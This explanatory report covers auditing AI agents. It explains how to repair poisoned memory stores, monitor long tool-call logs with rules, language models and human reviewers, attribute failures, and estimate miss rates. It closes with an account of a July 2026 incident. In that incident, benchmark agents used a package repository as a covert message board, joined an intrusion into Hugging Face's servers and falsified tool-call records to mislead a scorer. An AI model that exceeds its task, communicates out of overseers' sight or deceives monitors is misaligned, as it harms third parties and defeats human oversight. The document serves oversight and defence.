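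The average of the three differences, 43 points, hides the small effect on the third email. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots that use memory, describes the same problem and groups repeated runs by the pair they belong to. By that standard, the events team's 120 runs provide evidence about only three decisions.

Removing entry 640 alone might have no effect if a derived booking procedure contains the same instruction, so it is better to remove the whole family of related entries first and then restore them one at a time to see which ones matter. Removing the entire memory, an optional check in *Remembering More, Risking More*, can show that memory was involved but not which entry was responsible.

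To test an entry's effect, an auditor can remove it from the retrieved results and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, which isolates that effect. They can also delete it from a copy of the store and search again, which shows what a real deletion would do, since another entry may take its place. *MemPoison* (2026) tried both. After deletion and a new search, more than 90% of previously poisoned responses became clean at each of three difficulty levels. Some might have become clean on a rerun even with the entry still present, so an auditor should also do repeated runs with the entry present for comparison.

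### Clearing derived entries

If the auditor deleted only entry 640, its 14 descendants would remain. Deleting a message doesn't remove the memories derived from it either. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that a model derived 967 memories from 2,795 turns in one run on a set of long conversations. Deleted text can also survive in unused database space, index files and backups. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into its history table.

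*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) deletes a source record, confirms that it is gone, and tests whether a model can still recover the information from an earlier summary. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if the system also removes every message the model derived from the original.

Searching for similar text won't find all the entries derived from a deleted fact. *MemCut* (2026) measured how much of a deleted fact remained recoverable from related entries. After cleanup, facts that depended on a chain of relationships were the most recoverable type in 12 of 16 configurations. The evidence for these facts named the right people and companies but didn't use the wording of the deletion request, which may explain why the search missed it.

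Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose withdrawing the faulty entry and all its descendants at once, before repairing any of them. The system then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, tests the new versions and returns only those that pass. Rebuilding everything may cost too much, so it chooses which entries to rebuild by maximising

Σ (*w*ᵢ − *λc*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ.

Here *w*ᵢ is the value of rebuilding entry *i*, *c*ᵢ is the cost, and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. The variable *x*ᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds the entry and 0 if it doesn't. The system can rebuild an entry only if it also rebuilds every withdrawn entry on which that entry depends.

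In tests of six existing memory systems, 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries stayed available after a source became invalid. MemoRepair reduced this to zero, but its design guarantees that result when the lineage is complete, as it was in the test. If the lineage had missing links, some entries derived from the invalid source would remain in use.

MemoRepair did not restore most withdrawn entries. After a deletion, it rebuilt and approved 22.4% of the candidates in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. When somebody supplied a correction instead, the rates were 45.1% and 33.1%. Attempting every possible repair raised these rates by at most 3.7 percentage points, so the main obstacle was a lack of usable material rather than the selection method.

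The events team's auditor withdraws all 15 entries and then deals with the descendants as follows.

| Derived entries | Number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements of the false approval | 5 | Keep withdrawn |
| Summaries that combine it with correct information | 6 | Rebuild without it |
| Booking procedures that send the list | 2 | Remove the step and test the procedure |
| A note that Maria separately approved sharing the number of guests | 1 | Restore with a link to her message |

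The withdrawn text can go into an archive like TEPA's, which the agent doesn't search, unless somebody has a legal right to have it erased.

Changing the memory will not recall the three emails, so they need separate work. Maria can ask the venues to delete the list and can record their replies. The employer also has to decide whether to inform the guests.

### What restoring an earlier state misses

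Restoring the week-four snapshot would remove entry 640, since the assistant created it in week six. It would also remove the other 309 entries added since week four, bring back 30 deleted ones, and undo 45 changes. One of those changes was Priya's correction of note 212, so the assistant would again have the wrong account number for the Riverside Hall. Permissions withdrawn since the snapshot could also return.

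Selective rollback avoids much of this. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces a faulty entry to the claims, plans and actions that depended on it, keeps anything with independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter to the answer. The method can miss a contaminated step if the record lacks a link, or discard good work if the record contains a false one. The problem also recurred more often with this method than when the researchers recomputed more of the history. Rerunning a step that sends an email or makes a payment can repeat that action, unless the tool can cancel the first one or run in a test environment.

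Even after the memory is restored correctly, search indexes, shared folders and sub-agents may still hold copies of the old text, and the model's server may retain cached calculations. A session that is already running can also keep using the old memory. According to Chen and colleagues, Hermes inserts its built-in memory into the prompt when a session starts, so later changes affect only new sessions. The events team should therefore pause the assistant during the repair and restart its sessions afterwards.

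It's easier to prevent an external action than to reverse it. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a system held external actions in a buffer until it had checked them, which reduced irreversible mistakes. The events team could hold any email containing guest data until Maria approves it, though this would cause some delay.

### Checking the repair

Chen and colleagues compared memory contents before and after each repair rather than relying on the agent's claims about what it had deleted. The events team's auditor should do the same with a new snapshot, checking that the false approval is gone from every store and that the unrelated entries are intact.

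*memorywire*'s PurgeBench combines these checks with whether harmful entries return:

score = harmonic mean(*E*, *U*) × *R*.

*E* measures how completely the repair removed harmful entries, *U* measures how much useful memory it kept, and *R* measures how well it keeps the harmful entries from coming back. Because the harmonic mean is zero if either of its inputs is zero, a repair that wipes the store can't score well.

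The auditor then repeats the counterfactual test on the repaired memory in new sessions. For the Riverside Hall request, the assistant should send the list about as often as it did when the suspected entries were removed, which was 3 times in 20. Those three runs show that the model sometimes shares the list even without the false approval, so the team still needs a rule that blocks the assistant from sending it.

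The auditor should repeat the check after the next consolidation. Note 388, which correctly records Priya's suggestion, is still in memory, and another merge could turn it into an approval again. Giving the note a separate authority label that the merge can't change would reduce that risk.

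## Reviewing long tool-call logs with rules, models and people

The events team can read every record behind one wrong payment, but the company that runs the assistant can't do this for all its customers. If its agents complete 100,000 sessions in 100 days, one person spending 20 minutes on each would need more than 33,000 hours to read them. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, using fixed rules or language models, and people can read only a small share.

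### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code can check against recorded events. One example is that an agent may delete something only after an approval. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write this rule in a logic that can refer to the past. In words, it is

for every action *a*: destructive(*a*) → approved(*a*) at some earlier point.

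In one recorded run, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named "confirm for deletion" and then deleted something. A monitoring program checks the run.

1. It sorts the calls into classes by keywords in the tools' names. The search and the read are harmless, so it drops them.
2. It lists the other two in order, as an approval and a destructive action.
3. At the destructive action, it looks back for an approval, finds one and raises no alarm.

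In another run, the agent sent data outside the organisation with no approval anywhere in the log, so the corresponding rule for exports raised an alarm. These rules are coarse because any earlier approval in the run satisfies them, even one for a different object.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five such rules, covering deletions, switching off protections, payments, exports, and changes to settings or devices. They replayed existing records through the rules without running an agent. One set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden text tries to make an agent carry out an attacker's task. Another came from STAC, whose attacks cause harm through a series of calls that each look harmless. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

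These false alarms were mostly due to the logs. AgentDojo's users state their task once and never get another turn to approve anything, so none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. The rules therefore flagged every payment or export they recognised, whether or not the user wanted it. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The logs also lacked timestamps, so they could not be used to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

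In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the agent must ask the user before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations.

A more specific rule also helped by flagging a payment only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, it produced false alarms in 24.0% of harmless runs, down from 44.0% with the general payment rule, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs with many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. It would have flagged Tom's payment because account 7731 came from a web page. It would also have flagged the first genuine payment to any new venue.

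Such a rule depends on the log correctly recording where a payee came from. A planted line of false source information let 94% of the flagged banking runs pass. Linking each result to its tool call fixed this without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

Rules can also contain ordinary programming errors. An early version searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval and found it in the names of unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

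A larger limitation of rules is that much harmful behaviour has no distinctive sequence of calls. On R-Judge, a third set of agent records, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, because the harm usually lay in what the agent wrote. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested a default set of rules for file deletion, data uploads and access to system files, but the failures it studied were of other kinds, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal.

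### Language-model readers

A language model can judge what a message means, but a long session may not fit in its context. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software therefore has to split long transcripts.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits a transcript into segments, trying to keep each tool call with its result. The model then reads one segment in full, along with summaries of all the others. Summaries of earlier segments show where a piece of information came from, and those of later segments show whether the agent used or corrected it. The summaries can still omit a crucial instruction, as compaction does, so the reader should be able to open the original text.

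Reviewers next search for passages that need a closer look. A text search finds every mention of account 7731, while a model can find places where the agent treated a suggestion as an approval. In DeFA, the model examines every step and lists those that may have broken the task's requirements.

Classification means assigning each passage or session to a category, using a written guide called a rubric. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) used it to find agents that cheated in evaluations. Its rubric listed known ways to cheat, with examples of what to include and exclude. Three models read each transcript and gave every suspected case a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averaged the scores and reported cases with an average of at least 5.

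The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence. Ordinary code can check that a cited message exists and that any quotation matches it, but deciding whether the message supports the accusation requires a separate judgement. A specific finding such as "in step 14, the agent paid an account that appears only in memory note 212" is much easier to check than "the agent behaved carelessly".

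Shah and Kathrotia warn that hidden instructions can target models that process untrusted text. An attacker who planted text for the events assistant could add an instruction for any later reviewer to mark the session as safe. Analysis agents can also go wrong without an attacker, as some did in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

### Transcript-analysis tools

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK's AI Security Institute developed with the company Meridian Labs. Users write scanners, which read part of a transcript and return a result, such as whether the model refused a task or tried to call a tool that wasn't available. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, scanners can use text patterns or language models, and the tool can split long transcripts and handle compaction and sessions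 with several agents. It can also import records from other systems, including Claude Code.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, applies a rubric to each transcript and can then group the results. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model looks for attempts to open files that don't exist, and a second step groups these attempts by cause. According to *Search and clustering*, also from Transluce, the model's answers can include links to the passages they cite. Docent also helps users turn a vague category such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the model to follow.

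METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also uses Scout. Its *Running Scout Scans* explains how it scans for agents that game their scores or deliberately underperform, and for broken test environments. This shows that Scout is practical at scale, but it doesn't measure how often the scanners are right. Most of these examples come from evaluations, so a company reviewing real payments would have to write its own scanners for approvals and payees.

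The accuracy of Scout or Docent depends on the rubric, the model and the transcripts, so a single figure for either tool would mean little. Meridian Labs explains how to test each scanner against transcripts labelled with the correct answers. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by UK AISI, CAISI and others, advises combining such tools with human oversight and validation.

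Without validation, a model reviewing logs can do worse than guessing. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a 24-billion-parameter model whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The model labeled 99% of the runs failures. Its underlying scores ranked a failed run above a successful one 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Success depended on the final state of a database, and failed conversations could end as politely as successful ones. A stronger model might do better, but an auditor would do best to give any model the database record.

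### Finding the responsible step

After a failure, the auditor wants to know which step caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, which is how often a method identifies the exact step, from agent accuracy, which is how often it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

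Early methods were poor at locating errors in agent logs. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of three initial methods found the faulty step in 14.2% of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. Naagarajan and Streif quote 25.5% and 8.8% for the benchmark's two parts. On TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, long-context models performed poorly at locating errors that people had marked in agent records.

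| Test | Failed runs | Average steps | For comparison | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 natural failures | 22 | 14.2%, best initial method | 52.7%, DeFA |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 300 planted errors | 7.5 in the full benchmark | 72.0%, best rival | 80.3%, DeFA |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 natural failures | 156 | 13.2%, best rival | 24.1%, RCTA |

DeFA's advantage came largely from how it organised the evidence. Deng and colleagues also ran the three original Who&When methods with the same recent models, which scored between 14.7% and 37.5%. DeFA first builds a graph that links each step to later steps that used its information. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and looks for the correction that would have made the task succeed.

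In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a ranking in step 12, compared the two lists in step 16, and answered five instead of six in step 19. The retrieved ranking was correct, but the agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists. The graph connected the three steps, and DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

Filtering out distracting candidate steps before a model chooses among them also helps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this raised one method's step accuracy by 8.1 points to 50.0%.

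Finding the original error remains much harder in longer records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects failed runs in which a median of 48 steps followed the original error. In one, an agent read nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights, and later checks corrected a different part of the budget but left this mistake in place. The team's method, RCTA, compares suspicious steps with the instructions that led to them, to separate inherited errors from new ones. It still found the exact step in fewer than a quarter of runs. With the same model, the five other methods scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When but only 2.8% to 13.2% on LongRCA Bench. The tasks differed too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

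High scores on shorter tests also need careful interpretation. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors even though it scored each step without comparing it to the others. In one system, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, and models trained on those examples came to rely on this pattern. When the researchers added reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

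A method can also score well by guessing the decisive step from its position alone. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best position-based guess.

### What people add, and how often they agree

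People can interpret an ambiguous approval or phone Maria to ask what she meant. But in the test by Dai and colleagues, people missed most of the altered records.

Double reading exposes some of these mistakes. Two people read the same session without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science students marked the failures. Across 310 pairs of readings, the two readers named the same responsible role in 66.1% of cases but the same step in only 40.3%. In 38.1%, they chose steps more than 20 apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the team excluded 60 of 1,200 runs after final checks.

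Reviewers will probably agree more often on narrower questions. "Did anybody approve this account number before the payment?" has a clearer answer than "Which step caused the failure?" UK AISI suggests that one person can check an objective question but that a subjective one may need several. Reviewers should also start from the original log, because two people who read the same AI-written summary may agree only because they were both misled by the same error.

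Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly every session is harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a rule-based classifier with a person on 27 cases. The person called 21 clean and 6 problematic, while the classifier called 24 clean and 3 problematic. They agreed on 24 cases, or 89%, even though the classifier missed half of the problematic ones. Chance alone would give about 72% agreement, so kappa was 0.61.

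### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of a company's 100,000 sessions are bad, and a model reader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 90 bad sessions and 1,998 harmless ones. Only about 4% of its 2,088 flags are right, even though it classifies 98% of all sessions correctly.

If a share *b* of sessions is bad, the reader catches a share *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

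*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| Reader | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Catches 70.1%, wrongly flags 29.3% | 70 | 29,271 | 0.2% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The second row uses the rates that Kekatos and colleagues measured for their five general rules on AgentDojo. Real sessions would give different rates, but the row shows why the researchers consider those rules unsuitable for blocking actions automatically. The third row shows how few false alarms a reader can raise and still have half its flags be right.

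The first reader is useful even though most of the sessions it flags are fine. People would have to read 2,088 sessions instead of 100,000, and the 2,088 would include 90 of the 100 bad ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to rank runs so that people review the most suspicious ones first.

### What a random sample can rule out

Reading only flagged sessions can't reveal what the software missed, so people should also read a random sample. If a share *p* of sessions is bad, the chance that *n* random sessions contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

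*p* = 3/*n*.

An auditor who reads 300 random sessions and finds no bad ones can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% are bad, assuming the auditor would recognise a bad session. In a collection of 100,000, that could still mean nearly 1,000 bad sessions. If there were 100, the sample would contain none of them 74% of the time.

The calculation fails if bad sessions occur in clusters and the auditor also samples in clusters. Suppose a faulty update made all 1,000 sessions on one day bad, and no others. A random sample of 300 sessions from the whole collection would miss them only 5% of the time. If the auditor saves effort by choosing 10 of the 100 days at random and reading 30 sessions from each, the chance of missing the bad day is 90%. Reading three sessions from every day would be certain to catch the problem.

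Auditors can easily make the same mistake with customers, agent versions or tool calls. An auditor learns much less from 300 calls in five sessions than from one call in each of 300 sessions. A sample spread across days and customers can also miss a short burst of harm by a group of agents, so auditors need to search separately for unusual bursts of activity.

### What long sessions add

In a long session, the harm may come from a combination of calls. The two payments of €1,300 to Alder Catering were each within Maria's limit, but a rule that adds up payments to the same payee over seven days would raise an alarm at the €2,600 total. Such rules depend on reliable times and consistent payee names, and they may fire too late. In the STAC replay, the five rules raised an alarm before the harmful step in only 11.8% of attacks and at that step in 61.5%. An auditor working afterwards can use either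 alarm, but only the earlier one leaves time to step in before the harmful call.

Duties the agent never carried out are harder to find because they leave no event in the log. If Tom asks the assistant to tell the Riverside Hall about a guest's allergy and it doesn't, every call it did make may still be correct. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding safety benchmark on which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions and off-the-shelf models found at most 49% of the problems.

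Here too, reviewers may not find a step that caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. A better method is to record each duty with a deadline when the user assigns it, then flag any that has no matching action by then. A model can extract duties from the conversation, but somebody has to test how many it misses.

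The cause may also be in an earlier session, as it was with Tom's payment. The attribution tests above avoid this problem by placing the correct answer inside the run under review. For real sessions, the software should trace every recalled entry to the passage that produced it and show the reader that passage. It should also accept "the cause is outside this record" as an answer, or the reader will have to blame a step that didn't cause the failure.

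### A combined review plan

For the company's 100,000 sessions, a review could combine the three ways as follows.

1. Build a test set of sessions with known answers, including old incidents and planted faults. Keep some of it back for the final measurement.
2. Run specific rules on every session, such as checks for missing approvals, overused approvals, new payees and overdue duties. Send what they flag directly to people.
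3. Have a model read the remaining sessions and cite the exact steps behind each suspicion.
4. Give the sessions it flags to a second model from another company, with the relevant passages from earlier sessions.
5. Have two people read every session that remains, and a third settle their disagreements.
6. Have people read 300 random sessions from those that nobody has read, spread across days and customers.

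The next table uses invented rates. The rules find 40 of the 100 bad sessions and wrongly flag 100 harmless ones. The first model catches 80% of the remaining bad sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The second model keeps 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. People confirm 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Sessions flagged | Bad sessions among them | Share bad |
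|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| First model | 2,044 | 48 | 2% |
| Second model | 243 | 43 | 18% |
| People, reading the 140 and the 243 | 81 | 75 | 93% |

Two people would spend about 255 hours between them on these 383 sessions, and one person would spend another 100 hours reading the random sample. The plan misses 25 bad sessions, including 17 that the models fail to pass on and 8 that people misjudge. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the second will remove fewer false alarms than assumed in the table.

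A real auditor wouldn't know that there were 100 bad sessions and would have to estimate the miss rate from the test set. Suppose the company puts 100 known bad sessions through every stage and the review confirms 75. The plan's estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 82%. If the review also confirms 75 bad sessions outside the test set, the likely total there is about 100, with a range of about 91 to 114 from the uncertainty in the detection rate alone.

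Planted faults may make this estimate too optimistic. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that a classifier using only the words of the current step located 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. The natural errors came mostly from different kinds of task than the planted ones, which may explain part of the gap. The company should report the rates for planted faults and old incidents separately.

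Its report should also state how many confirmed findings a further check overturned, how often the two human readers agreed, and what upper limit the random sample puts on the share of bad sessions. With no bad session among the 300, that limit is again about 1%, which is too high to confirm that only 17 remain among the unread sessions. The sample can still reveal a common problem that no rule or rubric covers. All these rates apply only to the models, prompts, rules and log format the company tested, so changing any of them requires a new test.

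## An investigation at scale: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave text for other agents in Artifactory, the package repository from which they installed software, and they used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into its production servers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

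Both companies reconstructed what had happened, and so did three outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain their methods and mistakes in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The terms of access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, or roughly $300 for each transcript they examined. They could request data but couldn't themselves retrieve it from OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

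They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the last.

| Question | Short answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only one specified flaw, and later also requests from other agents |
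| What happened, and in what order? | The main board began on 8 July, agents shared Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the intrusion grew rapidly on 11 July |
| How did the agents reason? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to learn about the scoring or help other agents |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly to fool an automated scorer |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with shared tools, assigned work and coordinators |
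| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security damage extended, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that any other removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

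### Turning board entries into messages

OpenAI copied the relevant part of the repository on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them began with two letters that the agents used to mark their messages. The investigators examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of intentional communication.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. Agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. The investigators' software grouped the pieces, put them in order, joined them and tested whether the result was a valid file. It recovered 4,489 complete files and found another 1,366 that were clearly incomplete or damaged.

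The investigators also counted about 63,000 other messages. That number is approximate because the categories in their appendix add up to about 71,000, and another 82,000 entries fit no category. Most of the uncategorized entries appeared to be more pieces of files.

Files account for 87% of the entries but only about 9% of the messages and files combined. An auditor who counted entries would conclude that the agents mostly exchanged files, when they mostly exchanged ideas, questions and results.

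### Choosing the transcripts

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but only three were written by agents in the supplied transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace only a quarter of them.

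A search for known signs of an intrusion is more likely to find agents that acted in ways investigators already know about. It can miss an agent that supplied a tool or coordinated others without touching the target.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board's address. There were 1,196 of these, and the two overlapping sets together contained about 1,300. With the larger set, the investigators could follow the agents' joint projects from beginning to end. They also discovered that agents had falsified some records, which they had not learned in the first two visits.

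The rule worked because somebody had already identified the repository as a message board. Without an inventory of undeclared stores, nobody would have known what to search for.

### Linking messages to their writers and readers

Many messages made little sense on their own. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer". The agent's transcript shows that this meant the program under attack discarded the bug's output, so the agent could not use the bug to complete its task.

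Agents also chose their own names on the board, so the investigators had to find each author in the transcripts. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. From each section, it picked out up to five important messages that the agent wrote and up to ten that it read. Software then matched the writers with the readers.

The resulting database contained about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself held. The investigators think most of the extra messages were ones that agents tried but failed to post, along with some duplicates. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. It could not reliably tell attempts to alter records from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two groups.

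This lineage was reconstructed after the event. It can show that an agent read a message and then changed course. The investigators also had a model rate how much each message changed the actions of the agent that read it, but that rating is a judgement, and they did not rerun any agent without the message.

### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when individual actions took place. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example after running a command that displays the clock. Between two such moments, they spaced the steps evenly. If steps *n*₁ and *n*₂ have known times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the estimated time of a step *i* between them is

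*t*ᵢ = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁)(*i* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

Suppose step 100 happened at 14:00 and step 120 at 14:10. The estimated time for step 105 is then 14:02:30. If a single slow command took eight of those ten minutes, the estimate could be off by several minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

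OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The agent had seen the time for ten of these, and the investigators' times for them were right to within seconds. The investigators had estimated the times of the other ten, and were right to within a few minutes.

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report allows a further comparison.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds and shares Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
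| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, but they used earlier timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details, so the agreement between the two accounts is encouraging but not fully independent. The accounts differ on the first event, where the investigators mention two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14.

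### How much the transcripts covered

During the third visit, the investigators repeated their completeness test on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages, excluding files, from 7 to 13 July and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

- For 93 messages, it found the exact action.
- For 6, it found the agent responsible but not the action.
- For 1, it found neither.

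In most of the six cases, the transcript either ended too early or lost some of its content when the agent's container, its isolated working environment, was reset to an earlier state. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts captured just over 90% of the activity there. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board.

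In a sample of 100, finding 99 authors is compatible with a true share of about 95%, and finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share from 86% to 97%. The test covers only messages on the main board, so it can't show how many relevant agents communicated elsewhere.

### Missing and falsified records

Agents also communicated outside the main board. They left messages in other parts of the repository, shared files through an outside service and passed information through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the repository. The investigators' understanding is consistent with this estimate, but they didn't check it carefully.

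Agents could have changed the board before OpenAI copied it. By 19 July, they had gained administrator access to the system that ran the repository, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the runs that gained administrator access, so they could not rule out changes made after that point.

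A container reset could erase recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's context, while the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

Over 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool-call records. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. But an earlier search for deception had missed them, and the search that found them overlooked some known cases, so subtler falsification could have gone unnoticed. According to their recorded reasoning, the agents wanted to mislead an automated scorer that they expected to read the transcripts, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such scorer.

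OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained false outputs. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI was describing other runs, but the passage doesn't specify. An auditor would need to know, because an unaffected record would be the right one to compare with the transcripts.

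### Relying on analysis agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one and more than 300,000 hours to read them all. At OpenAI's limit of 400 million tokens a minute, software could read them all in about 16 minutes. The investigators ran twelve searches of the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. GPT-5.6 Sol listed relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5, and additional analysis agents studied the results.

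Such searches can be worthwhile. For example, the search for agents that tried to alert a human found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from several searches.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

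A harder problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as something harmless. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

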